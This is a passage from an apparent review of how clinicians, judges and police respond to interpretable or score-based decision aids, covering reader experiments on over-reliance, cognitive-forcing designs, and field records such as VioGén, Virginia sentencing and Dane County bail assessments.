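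| Three junior clinicians | 73.3% | 60.0% |

None of these differences is significant. Each person assessed five patients, so the overall gain is four more correct assessments out of 40, and the juniors' loss is two fewer out of 15. The model scored 80% on ten patients, but the figures behind that score imply three deaths, while the article describes five among this hospital's cases. Any comparison between the clinicians and the model is therefore uncertain.

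Confidence rose significantly across all 16 clinicians, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and they found the work less demanding. Junior clinicians' confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69. This would be dangerous if their accuracy fell, but two wrong answers are far too few to establish that it did.

In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians hovered over points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification" and worry that juniors may accept the output passively. However, the recordings include only three juniors, and frequent checking does not show that seniors caught more mistakes.

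The interviews contain better evidence that visible reasoning can expose an error. A chief physician noticed that the written summary cited a digestive disease although the patient's record showed a value of zero for it, and said doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. Another senior doctor distrusted the system after it gave high importance to a blood marker she thought irrelevant in that context. Readable output is most useful in cases like these, because the mistake contradicts something the clinician can check or already knows.

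Surprising output could be useful too. One doctor usually focused on albumin and potassium, while the system emphasised sodium and a hormone that regulates calcium. She said that this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research. But a clinician who sees an unexpected factor has to decide whether she has learned something or found a fault in the system, and her existing knowledge may not be enough to decide.

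### Comparing the experiments

The experiments differ most in what they compared the readable model with:

| Study | Readers | Compared with | Accuracy | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furby and colleagues | 12 dermatology clinicians, 10 images | No unaided group; everyone had sliders | 78.3%; model 70% | Right about half the time (estimate from three images) |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians, 65 scans | Same clinicians alone, then with prediction only | Error of 23.5, 15.7, then 14.3 days; model 9.4 | Moved towards advice no better than their own in roughly 10% of all estimates |
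| Yan and colleagues | 9 radiologists, 120 lumps | Same radiologists alone | 73.7%, then 78.7%; model about 83.5% | Mostly rejected the risk estimate but accepted the prototypes |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | AI without explanations | Summary claims gains in confidence and trust only | No result in the summary |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists, 16 images | AI without explanations | 2.8 points higher | No separate result in the summary |
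| Zhu and colleagues | 16 clinicians, accuracy for 8 | Same clinicians with ordinary records | 62.5% without, 72.5% with (not significant) | Some noticed contradictions with the record |

In the fetal and breast studies, the model was more accurate than the average clinician, and clinicians improved with its help but remained less accurate than the model. In the dermatology study with sliders, the clinicians were more accurate than the model on the ten images. These results depend mainly on how accurate the model was compared with its users, and an equally accurate black box might have produced similar results.

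The effect of readable reasoning can be measured only by showing clinicians the same prediction with and without it. In studies that made this comparison, estimates of fetal age improved by 1.4 days, which could be due to chance, and melanoma diagnosis improved by 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues also report a benefit from prototypes. A small average benefit is therefore plausible, at least when the reasoning resembles the clinician's own.

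The effect of letting these clinicians correct the model's reasoning has not been tested. A test would randomly give some dermatologists fixed concepts and others sliders, as Bogani and colleagues did with lay people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 78% to 83%, researchers would need about 980 diagnoses in each group, whereas Furby and colleagues had 120 in all. If each dermatologist read ten images, each group would need 98 dermatologists, and more if people tend to make the same mistakes on the same images.

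## Experiments on following wrong advice and on ways to prevent it

Several experiments have measured how wrong advice from a model affects people's decisions. Nearly all of them used black-box models with post-hoc explanations. Their findings about people, such as the effect of judging a case before seeing the advice, probably apply to interpretable models too, but their findings about explanations apply less directly because these explanations gave the user nothing to correct.

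### Lay people and generated explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. An AI model had classified ten of them correctly and two incorrectly. Each person saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the predicted diagnosis and told it to list visible reasons for that diagnosis, so it produced reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. It had no access to how the first model had reached them.

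The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with each display:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With generated text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the article by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, gives the same rounded figures for generated text.

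Every explanation made people follow the model more, whether the model was right or wrong, and text had the largest effect. The extra harm from text is less certain than it looks in the table. After allowing for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays.

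If all errors count equally, adding text was better on average than showing only the prediction. Text raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the model was wrong, so it would remain better until the model was wrong on about 42% of images. But missing a melanoma is worse than misjudging an ordinary mole, and accuracy rose by about 11 points on ordinary moles, while the averages imply a rise of only about one point on melanomas. People with help were also right less often (75.8%) than the model alone (83.3%).

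The texts often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, but rarely signs that were absent. In one case the model called an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, and the text cited its mismatched halves. A CBM could make much the same claim by displaying "asymmetry: present". Lay people could check the mole for asymmetry, but they didn't know how much is normal. Readable concepts may give little protection to people who can't judge them.

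Unlike these GPT-4V texts, which listed only reasons in favour of the diagnosis, a CBM can also show which signs it found absent and which count against its answer. A CBM screen that displayed only the top supporting concepts would lose this advantage.

People also seemed insensitive to the quality of the text explanations. When the model was right, even explanations that three dermatologists had rated as poor raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heat map did. When the model was wrong, text explanations weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy, so people were less likely to sense that they needed a second opinion.

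### Do physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, asking them to enter up to three possible diagnoses as free text for each of 12 photographs. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. With help, this rose by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, concludes that clinicians were not "tripped up" by incorrect assistance. This is hard to establish because the physicians' starting accuracy was only 11.5%. Most of their answers would have been wrong anyway, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another does not lower accuracy. A better test would count how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the model's wrong one.

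The physicians also rejected much good advice. The model was right on about 79% of the cases, but after seeing its predictions, the physicians' first choice was right on only about 33%. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they may often have listed the model's suggestion below their own. Some of their apparent resistance to the model's errors could be reluctance to rank any of its suggestions first.

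Text explanations seem to have helped physicians less than the prediction alone did. Physicians' first-choice accuracy rose by 17.7 points with text and by about 26 with only the prediction. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27), with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. Physicians who saw text did seem better at matching their confidence to their accuracy, even when the model was wrong.

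The experiment also made the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers chose cases so that it would be right about 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases in their test data was 47.8%. If physicians gained only from correct predictions, a model with 47.8% accuracy would have raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points instead of 21.5.

Expertise probably gives some protection against following wrong advice. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, also found much less automation bias among the more senior residents (an odds ratio of 0.09). However, the simulation used written case descriptions, so it did not test whether seniority helps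 people notice a wrong finding in an image.

### When experts follow a biased model

Wrong advice does more visible harm when clinicians are good at the task without help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested hospital clinicians with a standard model and one they had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, describes the design. Clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

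According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, the standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. The gains from two or three cases with the standard model would be needed to offset the loss from one biased case. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions.

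These explanations were image-based. Suppose a biased model finds fluid in the lungs of every elderly patient. A heat map over the lungs would look reasonable, but a CBM would display "fluid: present", which a clinician could check against the X-ray. This should make some biases easier to catch. The display would not help if the CBM identified the findings correctly but gave one of them too much weight.

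Explanations did not help with treatment decisions either. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians read descriptions of patients with depression, some with a recommended antidepressant and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, as judged by agreement with a panel of specialists. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) cites this study as evidence that convincing explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations.

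When advice does help, the prediction seems to provide most of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, then to 88.5% with heat maps, but the second rise was not significant. Nicolson and colleagues found a similar pattern with prototypes. Practice could again explain part of the pattern, because the neurosurgeons saw the heat maps last. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

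### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the model's. They then have to examine the case without the model's answer influencing what they see, and if the two answers differ, they have a reason to look again. Recording an answer first could also make people cling to a wrong one and reject good advice.

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if lay people and physicians decide before or after seeing the model's output. Half of the participants decided alone and then saw the output. The other half saw it from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy hardly differed. The estimated difference was half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, with a confidence interval of about seven points either way. Deciding first therefore neither clearly led participants to reject more good advice nor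 clearly improved their accuracy.

The evidence that judging an image before seeing the model reduces over-reliance comes from a different measure. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the model was right. Seeing the model first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, a rise that was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in the group with generated text. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance, but with 153 physicians spread over eight groups, 19 points is a difference of about four people.

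The measure also does not separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignores the model will still count as deferential if they answer incorrectly in both cases where the model is wrong. The chance of this is 9% for a lay person who is right 70% of the time and 78% for a physician who is right 11.5% of the time. This weakens the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they received advice, because less accurate people would be more likely to get the label even if nobody deferred to the model.

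Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments also give some support for deciding first. People who saw the model's weights were better at correcting its large errors when they had first made their own estimate. Overall, the evidence makes deciding first a reasonable but unproven precaution. It also takes time, which clinicians may not have in the emergencies where the FDA is most concerned about automation bias.

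Having people decide before they see the model's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Other forms delay the advice or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such designs can reduce over-reliance. But a delay slows every case, including those where the model is right, and a clinician who never asks for advice cannot benefit from it.

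Some designers would use the first answer to decide what to show next. Xu and colleagues suggest a brief explanation for routine cases and more evidence, including conflicting features, when the clinician and the model disagree. They also suggest calling in a second person when advice greatly changes someone's first assessment. Zewe describes a version where the model only proposes other conditions to consider. Xu and colleagues did not test any of these.

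### Comparison cases for checking a prediction

Solomon and colleagues tried to make predictions easier to verify. Their screen showed the model's diagnosis beside each chest X-ray, along with four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. A physician could use the examples to recall what the disease looks like and check whether the patient's X-ray matched. This approach resembles a part-prototype model, except that the examples aren't used to compute the prediction.

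The 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 X-rays, three with each kind of help. The researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on a third of them.

| | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 24% |
| Prediction only | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction, with optional heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and comparison cases | 69% | 27% |

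Comparison cases did not make physicians better at rejecting wrong predictions. They may have helped physicians accept correct ones, but a difference of five points is small when each figure has a margin of error of 12 points or more. The paper gives 70% as the overall accuracy with comparison cases, but that figure covers only the images the model got right. Accuracy over all the images was about 55%, compared with 52% for the prediction alone.

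The first row of the table shows why a baseline without advice matters. With comparison cases, accuracy was 69% when the model was right and 27% when it was wrong. Physicians without advice also did badly on the images the model got wrong, so those images were harder, and the gap alone is not evidence of severe over-reliance. None of the displays lowered accuracy below the level without advice, but these physicians, like those in Xu and colleagues' study, were already mostly wrong on those images and had little accuracy to lose.

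Solomon and colleagues see the most promise for comparison cases when physicians felt unsure. Accuracy was then about 30% with comparison cases and 15% with the prediction alone. However, physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the comparison cases may have affected when they felt unsure. The paper doesn't report how much time physicians spent studying the four extra images.

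The choice of examples may limit this method. Solomon and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both showed only examples of the predicted diagnosis. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, these similar images made lay people follow wrong advice slightly more often. Four clear examples of melanoma can make a doubtful mole look more like a melanoma. Showing examples of the most likely alternative as well would let people see which group the mole resembles more, although neither experiment tested this.

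### Warnings, training and uncertainty

Warning people that a model can err is easy, but it does not seem to be enough to stop them from following wrong advice. Bogani and colleagues warned their participants, and many still followed wrong answers. Xu and colleagues taught lay people the standard signs of melanoma, gave them practice questions with feedback and explained the displays, but wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy by at least 14.6 points. Every participant received this preparation, so the study cannot rule out that it helped somewhat.

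The same is true of a single confidence figure. All four displays tested by Xu and colleagues included the model's confidence, and people followed the model's mistakes with all of them. Measuring the figure's effect would require a group that did not see it. Orson Xu, the lead author, proposes in Columbia DBMI's account that a health model should sometimes display a plain warning not to rely heavily on its answer. This could reduce over-reliance if the warnings appeared mainly on wrong answers. If they also appeared on many correct ones, people might reject good advice or learn to ignore the warnings.

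Evidence on such designs is scarce. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review that found 37 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer, only three of which measured effects on people's performance or confidence. The paper calls for tests of calibrated uncertainty, of how clinicians override a model, and of what happens when they disagree with it.

### How a CBM screen might be arranged

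These results suggest an arrangement for a CBM that helps a dermatologist. It is an inference, and none of the experiments tested it.

1. The dermatologist sees only the image and records a provisional diagnosis.
2. The program asks her about the two or three concepts most likely to change the model's answer, without showing its values for them.
3. Where her reading differs from the model's, the screen shows example images with and without the sign, and she decides which value to enter.
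4. The model recomputes its answer. The screen shows the answer before and after her entries, along with all the concepts, including those that count against it.

The expert checks the concepts before seeing the model's answer, so that agreeing with the answer does not discourage her from checking them. She has not seen the model's values for the concepts either, so she can't simply accept them. Once biopsies or other experts had settled some cases, the hospital would have the error rates needed to decide which checks are worthwhile.

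The earlier mole example suggests how much the third step could add. With a 30% chance that the model missed streaks and a 20% chance that the dermatologist misreads them, she will disagree with the model on 38% of such lesions, correctly on 24% and mistakenly on 14%. If she enters all these readings, her check adds 0.12 correct decisions per lesion. If the example images led her to withdraw half of her mistaken readings and none of the correct ones, the gain would rise to 0.15.

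But the images could also lead her to withdraw correct readings. If she withdrew more than about 18% of them, the third step would do more harm than good. This risk is the reason to show examples both with and without streaks. Examples chosen only to match the model's reading would all lack streaks, and could push her towards that reading whether or not it was right.

The arrangement takes extra time on every case, since the clinician has to answer the concept questions before she knows whether she and the model agree. A clinic could skip the questions when her provisional diagnosis matches the model's, but it would then miss cases where both are wrong. The arrangement would also be unsuitable for lay users, who could answer questions about visible features such as colour but not about an atypical pigment network.

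Even with all four steps, some errors that the dermatologist and the model both make would remain. In the example, they agree that streaks are absent on 62% of lesions, but about one in ten of those lesions has streaks, or more if their errors tend to coincide. Nothing on the screen would prompt a second look at these lesions, so the clinic could find out how common such errors are only by having another dermatologist read a random sample of them.

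## Records from real use in hospitals, courts, police and child protection

Most of the evidence from real use comes from points-based scores and similar formulas, which courts and police forces adopted well before researchers revived concept bottleneck models (CBMs). None of the tools below is a CBM.

### The asthma rule in a pneumonia model

The best-known case of experts finding a fault by reading a model began in the mid-1990s, in a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals were to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program learned readable rules from the same kind of data, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

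*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers took this rule to the doctors at their next meeting, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home would deprive them of the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

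The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to remove it. They were more worried about patterns they could not see. If pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, in which asthma has a single weight that anyone can change, although it predicted deaths less well. On one dataset, it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the neural network.

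Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model, which avoided most of that price. They used 14,199 patients and 46 inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + contributions from ten pairs of inputs.

Each f is a graph that a doctor can read. The model ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, slightly better than logistic regression (84.3%) or a random forest (84.6%), a black-box method that combines many decision trees. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can correct this by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph. In an invented example, a patient's other contributions add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. An asthma contribution of −0.3 lowers the risk to 8%. Deleting the graph restores it to 10%, and redrawing the graph so that asthma contributes +0.3 raises it to 13%.

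It is hard to choose between +0.3 and +0.6 from the data, because few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. The repaired model will probably also score worse on test patients, because those with asthma usually received intensive care too. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model suitable for health insurers but not for deciding on treatment, presumably because insurers want to predict deaths under usual care.

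Reading the rest of the model revealed more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The original project had missed both. The heart rate graph had no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because the dataset recorded every normal rate as 0.

The experts read the model before anyone used it, with no patient waiting, and one repair would apply to every later patient. A doctor who saw only individual predictions would have to notice and undo the asthma effect each time. A review before use cannot catch a wrongly ticked asthma box or a misread X-ray, but a concept bottleneck model lets an expert correct such errors in individual cases.

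Such a review also becomes harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only the top six terms for each of three patients. Both models were demonstrations on stored records, so they don't show how many patients would benefit from repairing a model.

### A seizure score in intensive care

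Hospitals do use the 2HELPS2B score on current patients. Some seizures in critically ill people are visible only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A specialist reads an hour of EEG and adds points for certain features of the recording and the patient's history. The total indicates how long to continue, as QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator, sets out:

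| Score | Risk of a seizure within 72 hours | Length of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 12% | 12 hours |
| 2 | 27% | 24 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 24 hours |

The specialist supplies the inputs and can check the sum in her head. If a colleague convinces her that she missed a one-point feature, the total may rise from 0 to 1 and the recommended monitoring may increase from one hour to 12 hours.

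Doctors monitored low-risk patients for less time after hospitals introduced the 2HELPS2B score. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* covers 235 patients. Before the intensive-care doctor and the EEG specialist began to discuss the score every day, they monitored patients with scores of 0 and 1 for similar lengths of time. Afterwards, monitoring became shorter in every group, and significantly shorter for patients with a score of 0. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added the score to the standard EEG report at a Texas hospital, and average monitoring time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5%. In VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025), Clio Rubinos of the University of North Carolina also describes fewer hours of monitoring for low-risk patients and says that seizure detection did not get worse.

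These averages do not show how often doctors overrode the score, but the Texas figure suggests that they monitored many low-risk patients for longer than recommended. If "low-risk" means a score of 0, the recommended time is one hour. A 22.5% cut would bring the average down to one hour only if it had previously been about 1.3 hours, which is unlikely for patients on continuous monitoring. The doctors may have known something about these patients that the score does not count, or they may have been cautious.

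None of the low-risk patients in Texas had a recorded seizure, but this is reassuring rather than complete evidence of safety, because seizures that only an EEG can detect go unrecorded once monitoring stops. At a risk of 5%, about seven of the 134 patients with a score of 0 in the first study would have a seizure within 72 hours, and the first hour of EEG might miss some of these seizures. A hospital could estimate how many it misses by continuing to monitor a random sample of patients with low scores.

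### Spain's score for partner violence

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate her risk of further attacks. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a New York Times description of an officer clicking through 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. According to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, the program adds up the answers using preset weights. The resulting risk level determines the woman's protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button.

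A weighted sum can be as easy to read as 2HELPS2B, but only if the user has the weights. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that the psychologist in charge of VioGén called its formula simple but declined to disclose it. If officers don't have the formula either, they can check the answers they entered but cannot tell which ones produced a surprising "low" rating. The women whose risk is scored often have even less information. Eticas found that only 35% knew their risk score, and a woman who doesn't know her score has little reason to ask whether an officer recorded an answer wrongly.

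Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater, but they reportedly keep the program's level in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces this figure to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave the same figure a decade later in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. It is unclear whether anyone had measured it again.

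A wrong risk level can be fatal. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, and the police accepted the rating and gave her no further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. By the government's count, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. The Star also reports that a judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and that the program had rated 55 of those 98 women as at negligible or low risk.

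Whether that 56% shows that the score fails depends on how many women receive these ratings. Suppose, as an invented example, that 85,000 of 100,000 women are rated at the two lowest levels, and that 56 of them and 44 of the other 15,000 are killed. The rate of killings at the higher levels is then more than four times the rate at the lower ones. The score would separate the groups fairly well, even though most of the victims would come from the groups it rated safest.

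Other figures also suggest that the system has some ability to rank risk. About 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level later reported further harm. These percentages omit unreported violence, and 14% is high for a level called "low". Published evaluations have been fairly positive, but The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports criticism that the evaluators work on the system with the government. Eticas had offered a confidential audit from 2018 onwards. When the ministry took no action, Eticas reverse engineered the system from outside.

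### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia's experience was almost the opposite. Judges could read the risk score easily but often did not follow its recommendation. The state introduced the score in July 2002 to identify people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who could safely avoid prison or jail. Its inputs include the type of offence, age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet. The judge receives a cover page with a ticked box if the score is low enough for an alternative punishment, and can turn to the worksheets for the exact score.

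Judges followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative, but the score still influenced them. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than almost identical defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Overall, though, the use of prison and jail for these offences did not fall. Judges became more lenient with low-scoring defendants and harsher with high-scoring ones, although the state had intended the score only to reduce punishment. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

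One reason is that being young raised a defendant's score, while courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less responsible for their actions. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine points for five or more earlier periods in prison or jail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four.

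These overrides worked against the aim of imprisoning the people most likely to reoffend, but they were not necessarily mistakes. A judge can agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison unjust. Other uses of discretion are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew after its introduction, partly because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

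Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended range of sentences, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter afterward. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends damages a judge more than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers suspect that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if they were criticized for leniency.

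In 2013, Virginia replaced the score for non-violent offences with two new ones, one for drug offences and one for theft and fraud, and dropped the social and economic inputs. Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration or reoffending. In a 2024 version of their study, they still conclude that the original policy did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

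Judges' response to the recommendations has changed little since. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's 2025 annual report covers 4,225 assessed offenders in the latest financial year. Based on their scores, 49% were recommended for an alternative, and judges gave one to 49.3% of that group. The report puts judges' overall agreement with the guidelines in these cases at 88%. This figure is higher because a judge who rejects the alternative and chooses the ordinary prison or jail term still counts as agreeing.

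Judges did not make all of these decisions alone. Most convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence in advance. When a court doesn't follow a recommendation, the reason may therefore be a plea bargain rather than the judge's doubts about the score.

### A random test in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld a risk score from judges at random to find out what they would have decided without it. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of missing a court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the case number determined whether the judge saw the assessment. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation (*Experimental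 Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared 943 decisions made without the assessment with 948 made with it:

| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
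|---|---|---|
| Judge released, formula recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set bail, formula recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Showing the judge the recommendation increased agreement with it by about 6 cases in 100. The share of people who had to post bail stayed at about 25%, because the changes toward and away from requiring bail nearly cancelled out.

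Nobody can observe how people given bail would have behaved without it, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Random assignment offers a way round it. Count it as an error if the judge sets bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or releases someone who then misbehaves. Since everyone who would behave well is either released or given bail,

error rate = share who would behave well − share released who behave well + share released who misbehave.

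Nobody knows the first term, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it drops out of the comparison. Suppose that without the score, the judge releases 75 of every 100 people, of whom 60 behave well and 15 do not. With the score, the judge also releases 75, but 61 behave well and 14 do not. The score then prevents two errors per 100 cases, even though neither group's total number of errors is known.

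In the real data, the assessment did not significantly reduce errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. They could calculate only a range, because the outcome of release is unknown in cases where the judge set bail and the formula would have released the person. Even so, for missed court dates and new violent crime, the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge did, with or without the assessment. It too often recommended bail for people who would have behaved well. The judge's frequent overrides therefore seem to have been better on average than following every recommendation.

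This result comes from one county and may not apply to judges who respond differently to the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who were more or less responsive to the score and examined how this changes its estimated effect. A judge who followed the formula more often would also have followed more of its unnecessary recommendations for bail. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as "modest or nonexistent".

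*Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial to evaluate and revise the assessment, and includes the text of the police affidavits in its analysis. A judge who reads a disturbing affidavit may set bail despite a low score, and if the analysis left out the affidavit, her decision would appear to have no basis in the evidence.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether professionals follow wrong scores. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, a screening worker decides whether the county should investigate. A statistical model uses county records to estimate the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and the worker sees this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. The worker does not see how much each record contributed, so the tool is less readable than Virginia's worksheet.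 For the highest scores, a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

A technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

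They may not have suspected a fault. They had the caller's account and could consult county records themselves, so their own view of a case would match a correct score more often than a wrong one, even if they ignored the scores completely. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the recalculated score, which is itself an estimate and not a record of what happened to the child.

The case is still good evidence that people can resist a model's errors without seeing its reasoning if they have their own access to the facts. It is weaker evidence that they can resist errors they share with the model, such as when both rely on an old record that wrongly lists a parent as violent.

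### What an override rate means

It is tempting to read VioGén's 95% acceptance rate as over-reliance and Virginia's 49% as under-reliance. Neither conclusion follows from the rate alone. Let u be the share of cases in which a person would disagree with the score if they had not seen it, and k the share of those disagreements in which they give way. If nobody who already agrees with the score moves away from it,

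override rate = u × (1 − k).

VioGén's override rate of 5% could come from officers who disagree with the program in 5% of cases and never give way. It could equally come from officers who disagree in half of all cases and give way in 90% of those. The first group doesn't rely on the program at all, while the second leaves the decision almost entirely to it. To find out which is true, the police would have to record some officers' own assessments before the program displays its risk level.

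In Dane County, random assignment makes it possible to estimate k. The judge disagreed with the formula in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% after seeing it, so k is about 19%. This is low reliance by Guo and colleagues' definition, but it was probably appropriate because the formula alone did worse than the judge.

A high k is not necessarily a fault. If VioGén's level were more accurate than the officer's in most disagreements, officers would usually protect women better by accepting it. Whether the overrides in the remaining 5% of cases helped depends on whether officers raised the level for the women in greatest danger. The 55 killings after low ratings suggest that officers missed some of these women, but they don't show how many of those cases contained a warning that an officer could have recognised at the time.

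| | Decisions against the score's advice | Likely problem, if any |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén | About 5% | Too few overrides is possible, but officers' unaided judgements are unknown |
| Virginia, alternatives to prison or jail | 56% in the early years, 51% in the latest | Too many for the policy's aims, though some reflect a different view of justice |
| Dane County | 24.5% | Overrides seem better on average than always following the formula |
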